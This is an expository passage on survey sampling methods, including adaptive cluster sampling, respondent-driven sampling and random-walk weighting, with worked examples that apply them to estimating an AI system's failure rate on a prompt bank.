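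Mecatti and colleagues simulated this in six populations of 250,000 people with a prevalence of 0.5%. The share of cases in the sample was up to 1.5 times as high as in a standard survey, and the cost per case was up to 25% lower. With similar sample sizes, the typical error in the estimated prevalence was about 10% larger. The lower cost partly reflects their assumption that better route planning would cut the cost of the adaptive surveys by 20%. The extra cases and the loss of precision do not depend on that assumption.

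### Keeping the sample to a manageable size

A tester cannot know in advance how many tests the design will require. In the example, 13% of runs stop at the 200 initial tests. A run that hits only the network of 60 needs about 380, and one that hits all five networks needs nearly 500. If the bank contained a network of 2,000 failures, a tester who hit one of them would have to run them all. *Estimation of relative efficiency of adaptive cluster vs traditional sampling designs* (2013) points out that the tester also cannot choose an initial sample size that guarantees a given variance. Statisticians have proposed several variants that limit the problem.

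One option is to divide the population into groups, or *strata*, and draw a separate initial sample from each. *Stratified Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (Thompson, 1989) gives unbiased estimators for this design, including a Horvitz-Thompson form that multiplies the chances of missing a network in each stratum. Suppose that a filter marks 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts as risky, and that these include 50 members of the network of 60. With 100 initial tests in each stratum, the chance of hitting the network rises from 70% to over 99%. To limit the follow-ups, the tester can decide beforehand that prompts in different strata are never neighbours. This splits some networks into pieces, each no larger than its stratum. The estimates stay unbiased because the neighbourhoods are still fixed and symmetric.

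In a *two-stage sequential* design, the tester divides the population into blocks, runs a few initial tests in some of them, and then runs extra tests in the blocks where failures turned up. *An adaptive two-stage sequential design for sampling rare and clustered populations* (2008) bases the number of extra tests in a block on its initial results. *Adaptive rectangular sampling* describes this number as a fixed multiple $d$ of the failures found in the block's initial tests. If $d$ is 5 and two of ten initial tests fail, the tester draws ten more inputs at random from that block. The total number of tests cannot exceed $1+d$ times the initial number. The drawback is that the extra tests may land anywhere in the block, even if the failures are tightly clustered within it.

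In *adaptive rectangular sampling*, the surveyor visits every square within a set distance of an initial find and then stops, even if some of the new squares are also occupied. With a distance of one square, each find adds at most eight squares. But an occupied square at the edge of the searched area may have occupied neighbours that the surveyor never visited. Its inclusion probability is then unknown, because the surveyor would also have reached it if any of those neighbours had been in the initial sample. The surveyor can either check the unvisited neighbours or estimate how many are occupied. Estimating introduces a bias, which was negligible in the simulations when the sample was large enough.

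Salehi and Smith's own design is the most promising of these variants for pass-or-fail data. It is an *inverse* design, meaning that the surveyor stops after a set number of results of a given kind. The surveyor draws $k$ squares at random from each block and moves on if all are empty. Otherwise, the surveyor keeps drawing at random until $k$ empty squares have turned up.

In a survey of a rare buttercup with $k=3$, one block of 25 squares required nine draws, six of which landed on occupied squares. Such a run always ends on an empty square, so the share of draws that landed on occupied squares underestimates the block's true share on average. Leaving out the last draw gives 6 out of 8, or an estimated 18.75 occupied squares in the block.

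On the presence-or-absence map where the adaptive cluster design did badly, the inverse design had a variance 10% to 59% lower than ordinary sampling from the same blocks. It takes few draws from blocks that appear empty and more from those where the outcome is uncertain. However, the 59% reduction required sampling 136 of the 300 squares, and with 27 squares the reduction was only 10%.

The surveyor doesn't have to define neighbourhoods, which would suit prompts, but the blocks must separate areas with many failures from areas with few. Salehi and Smith calculated how many occupied squares their design would find if 49 were distributed among 12 blocks in different ways. It found 4.8 times as many as ordinary sampling when all 49 were in two blocks, and no more than ordinary sampling when they were spread evenly. On the real buttercup map it found 1.35 times as many.

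Inverse sampling continues until the surveyor has found a set number of rare units. *Inverse Adaptive Cluster Sampling with Unequal Selection Probabilities* (Salehi, Moradi and colleagues, 2015) combines this rule with adaptive cluster sampling. The rule guards against a sample with too few rare units to analyse, but it leaves the number of tests open-ended.

### Stopping before the search is complete

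If the outcome is pass or fail, a tester whose budget runs out halfway through a network can still use the Hansen-Hurwitz form, since it needs only the initial results. But the Horvitz-Thompson estimate will be too low on average. Suppose the tester hits the network of 60, stops after finding 20 of its failures and treats them as the whole network. The estimate divides 20 by 0.33, the chance of hitting a network of 20, which gives $20/0.33 \approx 61$ failures. But the initial sample hits the actual network only 70% of the time, so the estimate averages 42 failures instead of 60.

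Stopping the *initial* sample early causes a different bias. Suppose the tester draws initial prompts one at a time, follows up each failure completely and stops once the total exceeds 350 tests. Following up a failure uses many tests, so the last initial draw before the run ends tends to be a failure. The share of failures among the initial draws will therefore be too high on average.

The remedy is again to leave out the last initial draw, the one that exceeded the budget. Salehi and Smith credit this method to Pathak, who introduced it in 1976 for surveys with a fixed budget. It works because the earlier draws would have stayed within the budget in any order, so each was equally likely to have come first, and the first draw is an ordinary random draw from the bank. The average of the earlier draws is therefore unbiased, as long as no single draw can use up the whole budget. By the same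 reasoning, a tester who stops at the third failure, on the 250th random test, should report 2/249 (0.8%) rather than 3/250 (1.2%).

Leaving out a draw wastes some information. Murthy's estimator recovers it by weighting each unit according to how likely the final sample would have been if that unit had been drawn first. In Salehi and Smith's design, Murthy's estimator gives the same answer as leaving out a draw when every unit that doesn't meet the search condition has the value zero, as with pass-or-fail data.

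Some designs have no such simple remedy. Mecatti and colleagues considered capping the sample size of their tuberculosis survey, but concluded that a cap would complicate unbiased estimation because the teams might stop before reaching the end of the route.

### Confidence intervals from a few networks

A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. The usual interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors, which works well when the estimates follow a bell curve. In the 10,000-prompt example, with 200 initial tests and the Horvitz-Thompson form, this interval captures the true prevalence only 87% of the time. All of the misses come from runs that find no failures, because the estimate and its estimated standard error are then both zero and the interval contains only zero.

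*Empirical likelihood confidence intervals for adaptive cluster sampling* (Salehi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2010) reports that estimates from small adaptive samples often have very lopsided distributions, so the usual confidence intervals can perform badly. A common alternative is the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly resamples the data to see how much the estimate varies. The 2010 paper says earlier studies found that the bootstrap worked for the Hansen-Hurwitz form but did even worse than the usual interval for the Horvitz-Thompson form. *Bootstrap confidence intervals for adaptive cluster sampling design* (Mohammadi, Salehi and Rao, 2014) traces the problem to resampling methods that gave biased estimates, and proposes two corrected versions whose coverage came closer to the stated level.

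Accurate confidence intervals are easier to get when networks are small. *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals from Adaptive Sampling of an Insect Population* (Pontius and Christman, 1997) simulated surveys of a beet field with 325 plots and 277 webworms, searching around any plot with at least three webworms. Most networks were small, and the estimates were fairly symmetric. The 90% confidence intervals contained the true total 84% to 90% of the time.

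Published coverage figures can leave out the hardest cases. Meeden and Qureshi tested upper limits meant to exceed the true total about 95% of the time. Limits from the standard estimator exceeded it in 86% to 98% of samples across six populations. But these figures include only samples with at least three occupied squares, so they leave out 340 of the 1,000 samples from a population of African buffalo. Meeden and Qureshi argue that with fewer occupied squares, sensible estimates require prior information.

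Their own method supplies some through a prior distribution for the share of occupied squares, with a mean of about 1%. For an AI system, this prior could easily dominate the result. If 200 initial tests found no failures, it would give an estimated prevalence of roughly 0.3%, even for a system that fails on one input in a million.

Another option is to model how presence in one place predicts presence nearby. *Occupancy estimation for rare species using a spatially-adaptive sampling design* combined adaptive cluster sampling with such a model. In simulations, this gave intervals with much better coverage than simple random sampling with a traditional model. The improvement was greatest when observers often overlooked the species and its locations were strongly correlated. However, the intervals then depend on the model describing the population well.

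Pass-or-fail tests allow a simpler solution that requires no model. The number of failures in an initial sample drawn with replacement follows a binomial distribution no matter how the failures cluster, so the tester can use a standard exact interval for the prevalence. If none of 200 initial tests fails, the 95% upper limit on the prevalence is 1.5%. If two fail, the 95% interval runs from 0.12% to 3.6%.

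The follow-up tests can then raise the lower limit of the interval. If those two failures lead to the networks of 60 and 20, the tester has found 80 failures in a bank of 10,000. If all 80 are genuine, the prevalence is at least 0.8%, and the interval narrows to between 0.8% and 3.6%. The upper limit still comes entirely from the 200 initial tests.

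## How respondent-driven sampling works and how it weights its data

Adaptive cluster sampling starts from a random sample, which requires a list of the population. Nobody has a list of the people in a city who inject drugs. A partial list can produce badly wrong estimates. Salganik and Heckathorn report that 82% of the jazz musicians in a San Francisco union sample had received radio airplay, compared with an estimated 31% of all the city's jazz musicians. The second figure comes from respondent-driven sampling, which needs no list because participants recruit one another.

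### Seeds, coupons and waves

Gile, Beaudry and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Inference from Respondent-Driven Sampling Data*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The researchers choose two to ten *seeds*, members of the population whom they can already reach. They look for people from different parts of the population, and for respected ones whose support will encourage others to take part.
2. Each seed gives an interview, reports how many other members of the population they know, and receives about three numbered coupons to pass on to them.
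3. Anyone who brings a coupon to the study centre gives an interview and receives coupons too.
4. The sample grows in this way until it is close to the planned size.

The seeds form wave 0, their recruits form wave 1, and so on. Coupon numbers let the researchers trace who recruited whom. Participants earn money for the interview and again for each person they recruit. The payments also attract people who don't belong to the population or have already taken part, so staff have to check for both. In studies of drug injectors, for example, they may ask to see injection marks.

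In some earlier studies, respondents listed the people they knew and the researcher picked the next participants from the list at random. Salganik and Heckathorn explain why this works badly in hidden populations. Respondents hesitate to name people who could face prosecution, researchers struggle to find the people they pick, and US rules protecting research subjects sometimes forbid the practice. Coupons avoid these problems, but the researcher can no longer ensure that participants are chosen at random.

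The limit on coupons distinguishes respondent-driven sampling from *snowball sampling*. Coleman and Goodman introduced snowball sampling around 1960 to study the structure of social networks, but others later used the name for convenience samples of hard-to-reach groups. Heckathorn complains that people confuse these samples with respondent-driven sampling. A snowball sample typically includes every relevant contact of each participant, so it grows quickly but stays close to its seeds. If ten seeds and all their recruits each bring in seven new people, the sample reaches 500 in the second wave. If they each bring in two, it reaches 500 in the fifth wave, and if they each bring in one, in the 49th. Fewer coupons therefore mean more waves, which take the sample further from the seeds, but with too few coupons recruitment may die out.

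Adaptive cluster sampling takes every neighbour, as a snowball sample does, but only around units that meet the search condition. Respondent-driven sampling gives an uninfected participant as many coupons as an infected one. It follows contacts to move around the population and does not deliberately search where it has found cases.

### Why well-connected people appear more often

A person's *degree* is the number of people they know in the population. To work out how degree affects the chance of selection, Salganik and Heckathorn simplify recruitment to a *random walk* on a network. Each participant recruits one of their contacts, chosen at random, and the same person can take part more than once. All ties are mutual, so if A can recruit B, B can recruit A.

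Suppose A, B and C all know one another, and D knows only C. Their degrees are 2, 2, 3 and 1, which add up to 8. If D is the seed, C is certain to come next, so the early waves depend heavily on the seed. Over a long walk, however, each person is visited in proportion to their degree, so A and B each account for 25% of the visits, C for 37.5% and D for 12.5%.

To see why, let $d_i$ be the degree of person $i$ and let $D = \sum_i d_i$. Suppose that at some wave, the chance that the walk is at person $i$ is $d_i/D$. That person picks each contact with probability $1/d_i$, so the chance that the walk moves from $i$ to a particular contact $j$ is

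$$\frac{d_i}{D}\cdot\frac{1}{d_i} = \frac{1}{D}.$$

The degree of $i$ cancels, so the next recruitment is equally likely to follow any tie in either direction. The walk can reach person $j$ along any of $j$'s $d_j$ ties, so the chance that it is at $j$ in the next wave is $d_j/D$. Therefore, once the probabilities are proportional to degree, they remain so in every later wave.

The probabilities also approach these values from any seed if the network meets two conditions. It must be connected, meaning that a chain of ties joins any two people, and it must not force the walk to alternate between two groups. For example, if every tie joined a buyer to a seller, a walk that started with a buyer would be at a seller after every odd number of steps, however long it ran. A connected network avoids this if it contains three people who all know one another. After 20 steps from D in the example, all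 four probabilities are within 0.2 percentage points of their long-run values.

### From degrees to an estimate

Since the walk visits person $i$ with probability $d_i/D$ on each draw, the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator of the population total is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{y_k}{d_k/D} = \frac{D}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{y_k}{d_k}.$$

The researcher does not know $D$, or the population size $N$ needed to turn the total into an average. But replacing every $y_k$ with 1 gives an estimate of $N$, namely $\frac{D}{n}\sum_k 1/d_k$. Dividing the first estimate by the second cancels both $D$ and $n$:

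$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} y_k/d_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} 1/d_k}.$$

Volz and Heckathorn introduced this formula in *Probability Based Estimation Theory for Respondent Driven Sampling* (2008). The researcher needs only each participant's result and degree.

Suppose a tester links 100 prompts into a network by some rule of similarity. The system passes on 90 of them, each with 4 neighbours, and fails on the other 10, each with 12. The degrees add up to $90 \times 4 + 10 \times 12 = 480$, and the failing prompts account for 120 of these. A long walk therefore spends 25% of its time on failures, although only 10% of the prompts fail. If 25 of 100 visits land on failures, the weighted estimate is

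$$\frac{25/12}{25/12 + 75/4} = \frac{2.08}{20.83} = 10\%.$$

The walk finds more failures than random sampling here only because the failing prompts have more neighbours than the passing ones. If failing prompts had 4 neighbours and passing prompts had 12, 3.6% of visits would land on failures.

The estimator is only approximately unbiased, even if the walk starts with the right probabilities. The numerator and denominator are each unbiased up to the same constant, but the ratio of two unbiased estimates is generally biased. With a single visit, the weights cancel and the estimate is either 0 or 100%, averaging 25% in the example. The average falls to 15.6% with two independent visits and about 10.07% with 100. The bias is roughly proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of visits, so it matters little in a study of several hundred people. Visits in a real walk are not independent,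 which mainly affects the precision of the estimate.

This formula came after two earlier attempts. Heckathorn's original paper of 1997 made assumptions strong enough to treat the share of cases in the sample as the share in the population. Gile and colleagues call these assumptions heroic and say that they were never widely believed. Salganik and Heckathorn's 2004 estimator instead uses the fact that the number of ties from group A to group B must equal the number from B to A. If $P$ is a group's share of the population, $\bar d$ its average degree and $C$ the share of its ties that lead to the other group, then

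$$P_A\,\bar d_A\,C_{AB} = P_B\,\bar d_B\,C_{BA}.$$

If half of the failing prompts' 120 links lead to passing prompts, then 60 of the passing prompts' 360 links, or one in six, lead back to failing prompts. The equation becomes $P_A \times 12 \times \tfrac12 = (1-P_A) \times 4 \times \tfrac16$, which again gives $P_A = 10\%$. In a real study, researchers estimate the shares of cross-group links from who recruited whom.

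In *Respondent-Driven Sampling: An Assessment of Current Methodology*, Gile and Handcock (2010) found that the 2008 estimator had a lower mean squared error than the 2004 estimator in almost all of their simulations. Gile and colleagues nevertheless consider the 2004 estimator less sensitive to the choice of seeds, because it does not weight participants directly.

### Mutual ties, random choices and honest counts

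Both estimators require that ties are mutual, that recruits are a random choice among the recruiter's contacts, and that participants report their degrees accurately. They also require either suitable seeds or enough waves that the sample no longer depends on the seeds, and a population large enough that sampling can be treated as if people could take part more than once.

If ties are not mutual, a person's chance of recruitment depends on how many people would recruit *them*, which they may not know. If someone names 5 contacts but 20 people would name them, they are roughly four times as likely to appear as their answer implies, and the estimate gives them about four times too much weight. Gile and colleagues describe a study of male heads of household in Ugandan villages, in which participants listed their eligible contacts. Recruiters had listed only 30% of the people they later recruited.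 Incomplete lists may explain some of the mismatch, but they would also make the reported degrees wrong. For prompts, a tester can guarantee mutual ties by defining neighbourhoods symmetrically, as adaptive cluster sampling also requires.

The assumption that participants choose recruits at random is harder to defend, and Goel and Salganik (2009), in *Respondent-driven sampling as Markov chain Monte Carlo*, consider it almost certainly false in most studies. Some drug injectors in Chicago favoured their close contacts, and the payments strengthened this tendency. In Brazil, Ukraine and Estonia, some men who have sex with men avoided taking part because the study included an HIV test. Volz and Heckathorn reply that unequal choices matter only if they are related to degree or to the trait under study, but avoiding an HIV test may well be related to having HIV.

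Gile and Handcock simulated a population in which participants were 20% more likely to pick an infected contact than an uninfected one. The estimated prevalence rose by a similar amount whether the seeds were all infected, all uninfected or chosen without regard to infection. In the 100-prompt example, if half of the failing prompts' links lead to other failures, a similar preference for failures would raise the long-run estimate from 10% to 12.4%. More waves would not remove this error, because each new recruitment has the same bias.

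Errors in reported degree cancel if everyone exaggerates by the same factor, but they bias the estimate if they differ between groups. If the failing units in the example reported 6 contacts instead of 12, the estimate would be 18%. Even without such a difference, people tend to round to multiples of 5 or 10, which Gile and colleagues say can cause considerable bias. Errors in small reported degrees have the most influence, because a participant who reports one contact counts as much as 100 participants who report 100 each.

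### Seeds and the number of waves

Because the walk's position eventually stops depending on where it started, Salganik and Heckathorn argue that the choice of seeds matters little. In one of their simulations, they drew the seeds with probability proportional to the square of degree, which favours well-connected people too strongly. With a sample of 500, the average estimate was still within about 0.1 percentage points of the true value.

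Gile and Handcock used simulations to test the effect of seeds that were unrepresentative in the trait being measured. Their simulated population had 1,000 people with an average of seven contacts each, and 20% were infected. A tie between two infected people was five times as likely as a tie between an infected and an uninfected person. Each sample contained 500 people. The estimates showed no appreciable bias when seeds were chosen without regard to infection. They were too high when all the seeds were infected and too low when none were. The bias was larger with 20 seeds and four waves than with six seeds and six waves.

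The influence of the seeds fades more slowly when people tend to know others like themselves, a tendency sociologists call *homophily*. *Improved Inference for Respondent-Driven Sampling Data with Application to HIV Prevalence Estimation* (Gile, 2010) varied homophily in a similar population, using only infected seeds. The typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was as follows.

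| Ties between two infected people, relative to mixed ties | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 1.7 |
| 5 times as likely | 3.9 |
| 13 times as likely | 12.3 |

A 12-point error is large when the true prevalence is 20%. It matters for anyone starting a random walk from known failures, because those seeds all have the trait being measured.

Researchers can try to reduce the bias by discarding the early waves, as statisticians do when they simulate random walks. Gile and Handcock found that dropping the first wave along with the seeds removed nearly all of the bias, but dropping two waves reversed it. Infected seeds tend to recruit infected people, who cannot appear in a later wave once they have taken part in a discarded one, so the remaining sample contains too few infected people.

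Researchers disagree about how many waves are enough. Volz and Heckathorn point out that only a few acquaintances separate most people, so recruitment can reach almost anyone in a few steps. But this does not ensure that it reaches each person with the right probability. Gile and colleagues report that field studies nearly always have fewer than 20 waves, too few for each person's chance of selection to become proportional to degree. They think it more realistic to hope that the sample reaches roughly the right mix of groups.

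Respondent-driven sampling can reach only people who are connected to the seeds by a chain of ties, however many waves it runs. In random networks with an average of five ties per person, about 99% of people belong to one connected component, and participants in field studies usually report more ties than that. Any estimate still applies only to the component containing the seeds. Salganik and Heckathorn advise against using the method for groups such as tax evaders, who have little contact with one another.

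### Sampling a large share of the population

The random walk can return to the same person, whereas a real participant takes part only once. This difference has little effect when the sample is a small part of the population. Gile and colleagues cite simulations in which it caused very little bias in samples of up to 20% of the population.

Larger samples can go badly wrong. If a tester in the 100-prompt example tests every prompt once, the raw failure rate is exactly 10%. Weighting by degree would give

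$$\frac{10/12}{10/12 + 90/4} = 3.6\%.$$

Every prompt was certain to enter the sample, so the failing prompts no longer have the advantage that the weights correct for. Gile and Handcock saw the same effect when they sampled 95% of a simulated population in which infected people had three times as many contacts as others. All the estimates were less than half the true prevalence. Infected and uninfected people can also differ in their number of contacts in real populations. In a study of male drug injectors in Tijuana, those without syphilis had about 1.7 times as many contacts as those with it.

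Allowing people to take part more than once would not necessarily improve the estimates. When Gile and Handcock simulated this, the bias from unrepresentative seeds became much worse, because a sample that started among infected people could keep returning to them instead of having to move on to new people.

Gile's solution calculates weights for a process that never selects the same person twice. In *successive sampling*, each new participant comes from the people not yet sampled, with probability proportional to degree. A walk without repeats would, on average, select people this way in a network whose ties join people at random. A well-connected person is likely to enter early but can enter only once, so inclusion probabilities rise less than proportionally with degree.

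Calculating these probabilities requires the number of people with each degree in the whole population, which the researcher does not know. Gile therefore estimates the numbers and the probabilities together:

1. Start by assuming that inclusion probabilities are proportional to degree.
2. Use them to weight the sample and estimate how many people in the population have each degree.
3. Simulate many successive samples from a population with those numbers, and record how often people of each degree enter.
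4. Use these frequencies as the new inclusion probabilities and repeat steps 2 and 3.

Gile recommends three rounds of at least 2,000 simulated samples. The final estimate has the same form as Volz and Heckathorn's, with the estimated inclusion probabilities in place of the degrees.

Suppose successive sampling selects 50 of the 100 prompts. Each failing prompt has about an 84% chance of being selected and each passing prompt about 46%, a ratio of 1.8 rather than the 3 that degree weighting assumes. The sample contains 8.4 failures on average. Weighting by degree gives an estimated failure rate of about 6%, while weighting by the correct inclusion probabilities gives 10%. Gile's method gives the raw failure rate if the sample covers the whole population, and the same estimate as degree weighting if the population is very large.

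In all of Gile's simulations, the new estimator had a lower mean squared error than degree weighting. It needs the size of the population, which is usually unknown. A wrong guess at the size brought back some bias, though usually less than degree weighting had.

In a survey of drug users in a Caribbean city, the estimated HIV prevalence depended heavily on the guessed population size. With 285 usable participants, the estimate was 6.2% if the city was assumed to have 301 drug users and 9.6% if it was assumed to have 6,000. In a survey of men who have sex with men in the same city, the supply of new recruits ran out at 270 participants, short of the planned 300. Gile took this as evidence that the study had reached most of the men it could reach, whatever the size of the wider population. A tester with a fixed prompt bank would know the bank's size and would not have to guess it.

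The correction does not remove bias from the seeds or from participants' choices. *On the impossibility of constructing good population mean estimators*, a 2012 paper on respondent-driven sampling, argues that successive sampling approximates most field studies poorly, and that nobody has shown how to adapt Gile's method when it fails.

### Refusing some moves

Instead of correcting the weights afterwards, a researcher who controls the walk can change its route so that it visits everyone equally often. The *Metropolis-Hastings walk* does this by sometimes refusing to move. From unit $i$, it picks a neighbour $j$ at random and moves there with probability $\min(1, d_i/d_j)$. Otherwise it stays at $i$ and counts $i$ again. The chance of moving from $i$ to $j$ is then

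$$\frac{1}{d_i}\min\left(1,\frac{d_i}{d_j}\right) = \min\left(\frac{1}{d_i},\frac{1}{d_j}\right),$$

which is the same as the chance of moving from $j$ to $i$. If all units are equally likely at one step, the moves in each direction balance and they remain equally likely at the next. In the 100-prompt example, the walk accepts only a third of the proposed moves from a passing prompt to a failing one, but every move in the other direction. In the long run it spends 10% of its time on failures, so the raw failure rate needs no weights.

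Gjoka, Kurant and colleagues (2009) tested this on a real network in *A Walk in Facebook*. At the time, Facebook identified users by numbers short enough to guess, which made an almost ideal comparison possible. The researchers tried 18.5 million random numbers and obtained a uniform sample of 984,000 users with at least one friend, who had 94 friends on average. The average was 95 in the Metropolis-Hastings walk and 338 in an unweighted random walk. It was 323 in a crawl that took in all of a user's friends before moving further out, as a snowball sample does. The bias of such a crawl is much harder to correct than that of a random walk, because its selection probabilities depend on the network in a complicated way.

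Because they refuse some moves, the Metropolis-Hastings walks reached only 957,000 different users in about 2.3 million visits, while the plain random walks reached 2.19 million users in the same number of visits. Gjoka and colleagues found that weighting the plain walk by degree afterwards was more efficient in practice. The main advantage of the Metropolis-Hastings sample is that people can use it without knowing how to weight it.

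Software can run either walk because it can look up a unit's neighbours, count each neighbour's own neighbours before deciding whether to move, and visit the same unit as often as necessary. It can also run walks much longer than a field study could. Gjoka and colleagues ran 28 walks of 81,000 steps and discarded the first 6,000 steps of each. *Random walks and diffusion on networks* (2016) notes that researchers have also used the Metropolis-Hastings walk on peer-to-peer networks.

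In a field study, by contrast, participants choose the recruits, so researchers cannot set the probabilities of moving from one person to another, as Volz and Heckathorn observe. To run a Metropolis-Hastings walk, researchers would have to learn how many contacts each potential recruit has before deciding whether to admit them. They would also have to turn some willing people away and count the previous participant again instead.

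If a network is in separate pieces, a walk can never leave the piece where it starts, even when the researcher controls its moves. *Sampling Online Social Networks* (2022) therefore adds jumps between pieces. But jumping with known probabilities requires a way to draw units directly, such as a list or guessable user numbers, and a study of a hidden population has neither.

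## Why respondent-driven estimates are imprecise when groups are closely knit

Even with correct weights, estimates are less precise when recruitment doesn't move easily around the network. If people mostly recruit members of their own group, ten participants in a row may provide little more information than one.

### How a walk gets stuck

In 2009, Goel and Salganik analysed a population of two equal groups with stronger ties within each group than between them. They had in mind cases such as Belgrade, where street sex workers have little contact with those working for agencies. If HIV were more common in one group, a study that happened to recruit mostly street workers would give a very different estimate of prevalence from one that recruited mostly agency workers.

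Let $c$ be the chance that a participant recruits someone from the other group. Members of A score 1 and members of B score −1. A recruit's average score is $(1-c) - c = 1-2c$ if the recruiter is in A, and $-(1-2c)$ if the recruiter is in B. The correlation between recruiter and recruit is therefore $\lambda = 1-2c$, and the correlation between two people $k$ recruitments apart is $\lambda^k$.

If each participant recruits one other, the variance of the sample average depends on the sum of these correlations. For a long chain, the design effect is

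$$1 + 2(\lambda + \lambda^2 + \lambda^3 + \dots) = \frac{1+\lambda}{1-\lambda} = \frac{1-c}{c}.$$

Dividing the number of participants by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would be equally precise.

| Chance of recruiting from the other group | Correlation between recruiter and recruit | Design effect | Effective size of a sample of 500 |
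|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 500 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 3 | 167 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 9 | 56 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 19 | 26 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 99 | 5 |

These figures apply when the researcher is estimating the size of the groups themselves. For another trait, the design effect is $1 + 2b\lambda/(1-\lambda)$, where $b$ is the share of the trait's variance that lies between the groups. Suppose 5% of recruitments cross between groups and 20% of the population is infected. If the infection rates are 30% in A and 10% in B, $b$ is about 6% and the design effect is 2.1. If they are 40% and 0%, $b$ is 25% and the design effect is 5.5. At a fixed prevalence, the estimate becomes less precise as the trait becomes more clustered.

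In the 30% and 10% case, the variance is double that of independent observations even though there is no shortage of ties between infected and uninfected people, which was earlier researchers' main worry. Infected participants recruit an infected person 24.5% of the time, and uninfected participants do so 18.9% of the time. Goel and Salganik also showed that many small, closely knit groups can produce exactly the same spread of estimates as two large ones. A researcher could easily miss dozens of small cliques, but would probably notice a population split in two.

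Respondent-driven sampling is least precise for strongly clustered traits, which are the traits that testers have most reason to study by following links. Suppose a system fails on 1% of the prompts in a bank, every prompt has the same number of neighbours, and 90% of a failing prompt's neighbours also fail. A random walk of 1,000 steps lands on ten failures on average. But each visit to the failing prompts lasts ten steps on average, so the walk makes only about one visit. About 36% of such walks find no failures at all, whereas 1,000 random tests would almost certainly find some. The walk estimates the failure rate only about as precisely as 50 random tests would.

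### Simulations on 85 real networks

In *Assessing respondent-driven sampling*, Goel and Salganik (2010) measured the problem by simulating studies on real networks that researchers had already mapped. One network had 4,430 people and came from Project 90, a study of drug users, sex workers and their partners in Colorado Springs. The other 84 were friendship networks of 25 to 2,539 students from American schools in the Add Health study.

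The simulated studies met all the assumptions behind the weights, so recruitment was random and people could take part more than once. Everyone invited took part. Each study began with ten seeds, drawn with probability proportional to degree. Participants each recruited zero to three others, in proportions taken from a real study of drug injectors in Mexico, until the sample reached 500. Goel and Salganik repeated this 10,000 times on each network.

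The average bias was less than 0.05 percentage points, as the theory predicts. The variance was much larger than researchers had assumed.

| | Project 90 | Add Health |
|---|---|---|
| Traits measured | 13 | 46 |
| Median design effect | 11.0 | 5.9 |
| Median share of 95% confidence intervals containing the true value | 52% | 62% |

With a design effect of 11, a sample of 500 is as precise as a simple random sample of about 45. The design effects in Project 90 ranged from 5.7 to 58.3. A review of 91 field studies found that more than half assumed a design effect below 1.5 when choosing their sample size, and none assumed more than 2.5. Detecting a fall in unsafe injection from 40% to 30% takes about 350 people in each of two simple random samples. With a design effect of 5, it takes about 1,750 in each, more than almost any study had recruited.

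Goel and Salganik also compared the weighted estimate with the plain average of the sample. In Add Health, the typical error was 2.6 percentage points with weights and 2.5 without. In Project 90, it was 3.4 with weights and 4.1 without. Weighting by degree matters only if the trait is related to the number of contacts, and for most traits the relationship was weak. In Project 90, drug dealing, sex work and unemployment were more strongly related to it. For these traits, weighting reduced the typical error by 6 to 13 percentage points, but the design effects were still above 10.

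Removing everyone with a single tie from Project 90 hardly changed the result. In the schools, counting only friendships in which both students named each other raised the median design effect from 5.9 to 18.9. These maps of networks may be incomplete, and school friendships may be a poor guide to the contacts of drug injectors. Field studies could in principle do better than the simulations, but they also have to cope with badly chosen seeds, refusals and inaccurate degrees.

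### When recruiting more people barely helps

In a single chain, the design effect levels off as the chain grows, so quadrupling the sample eventually halves the standard error. But most studies give each participant several coupons. Recruits of the same person tend to resemble one another, as do the people they recruit, so a branching sample contains many more closely related pairs than a chain of the same size.

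If everyone in a study recruits $m$ others, each participant in the latest wave shares a recruiter $j$ waves back with about $m^j$ people in that wave. Each of these people is $2j$ recruitments away, up to the shared recruiter and down again, so the correlation is $\lambda^{2j}$ and together they contribute about $(m\lambda^2)^j$ to the sum of correlations. If $m\lambda^2$ is less than 1, the contributions shrink as $j$ grows and their sum levels off. If it is greater than 1, more distantly linked participants contribute more in total than close ones, because their numbers grow faster than their correlations fall.

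Rohe (2015), in *Network driven sampling; a critical threshold for design effects*, proved this for networks in general. The general result replaces $\lambda$ with the second eigenvalue of the *transition matrix*, the table of each person's chances of recruiting each other person. An eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern across the population that one step of recruitment only multiplies by a constant, shrinking or flipping it, and the eigenvalue is that constant. The first eigenvalue is always 1. The second, $\lambda_2$, belongs to the pattern that fades most slowly. In the two-group example, that pattern is the difference between A and B, and $\lambda_2 = 1-2c$. If the network is in two separate pieces, $\lambda_2$ is 1 and the difference between them never fades.

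Rohe first derived an exact formula for the variance of the sample average, for a walk that can revisit people and whose seed comes from the long-run distribution:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \sum_{\ell \ge 2} b_\ell\,\sigma^2\, E\big[\lambda_\ell^{D}\big],$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the trait, $b_\ell$ is the share of it that follows pattern $\ell$, and $D$ is the number of recruitments separating two randomly chosen members of the sample. Longer distances between participants reduce the variance, but in a branching sample distances grow only with the logarithm of the sample size.

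This gives a critical threshold of $1/\lambda_2^2$ for $m$, the average number of recruits per participant. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the design effect stays bounded when $m$ is below the threshold and keeps growing with the sample size $n$ when $m$ is above it. The result requires $\lambda_2$ to be positive and the trait to be correlated with the second eigenvector. A trait unrelated to the network's main division isn't affected by that division, though a weaker division could still make its estimate imprecise. Above the threshold, the standard error falls in proportion to $n^{\log_m \lambda_2}$, which is slower than the usual $n^{-1/2}$.

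When each participant recruits two others, the threshold is $\lambda_2 \approx 0.71$. In the two-group example, $\lambda_2$ exceeds this threshold when fewer than about 15% of recruitments cross between groups. Once the sample is large, halving the standard error takes almost nine times as many participants if 10% of recruitments cross, and 96 times as many if 5% cross. One seed followed by eight waves of recruitment produces a sample of 511 people. At 5% crossing, this sample gives about as much precision as three independent observations, compared with 27 if each person had recruited only one other.

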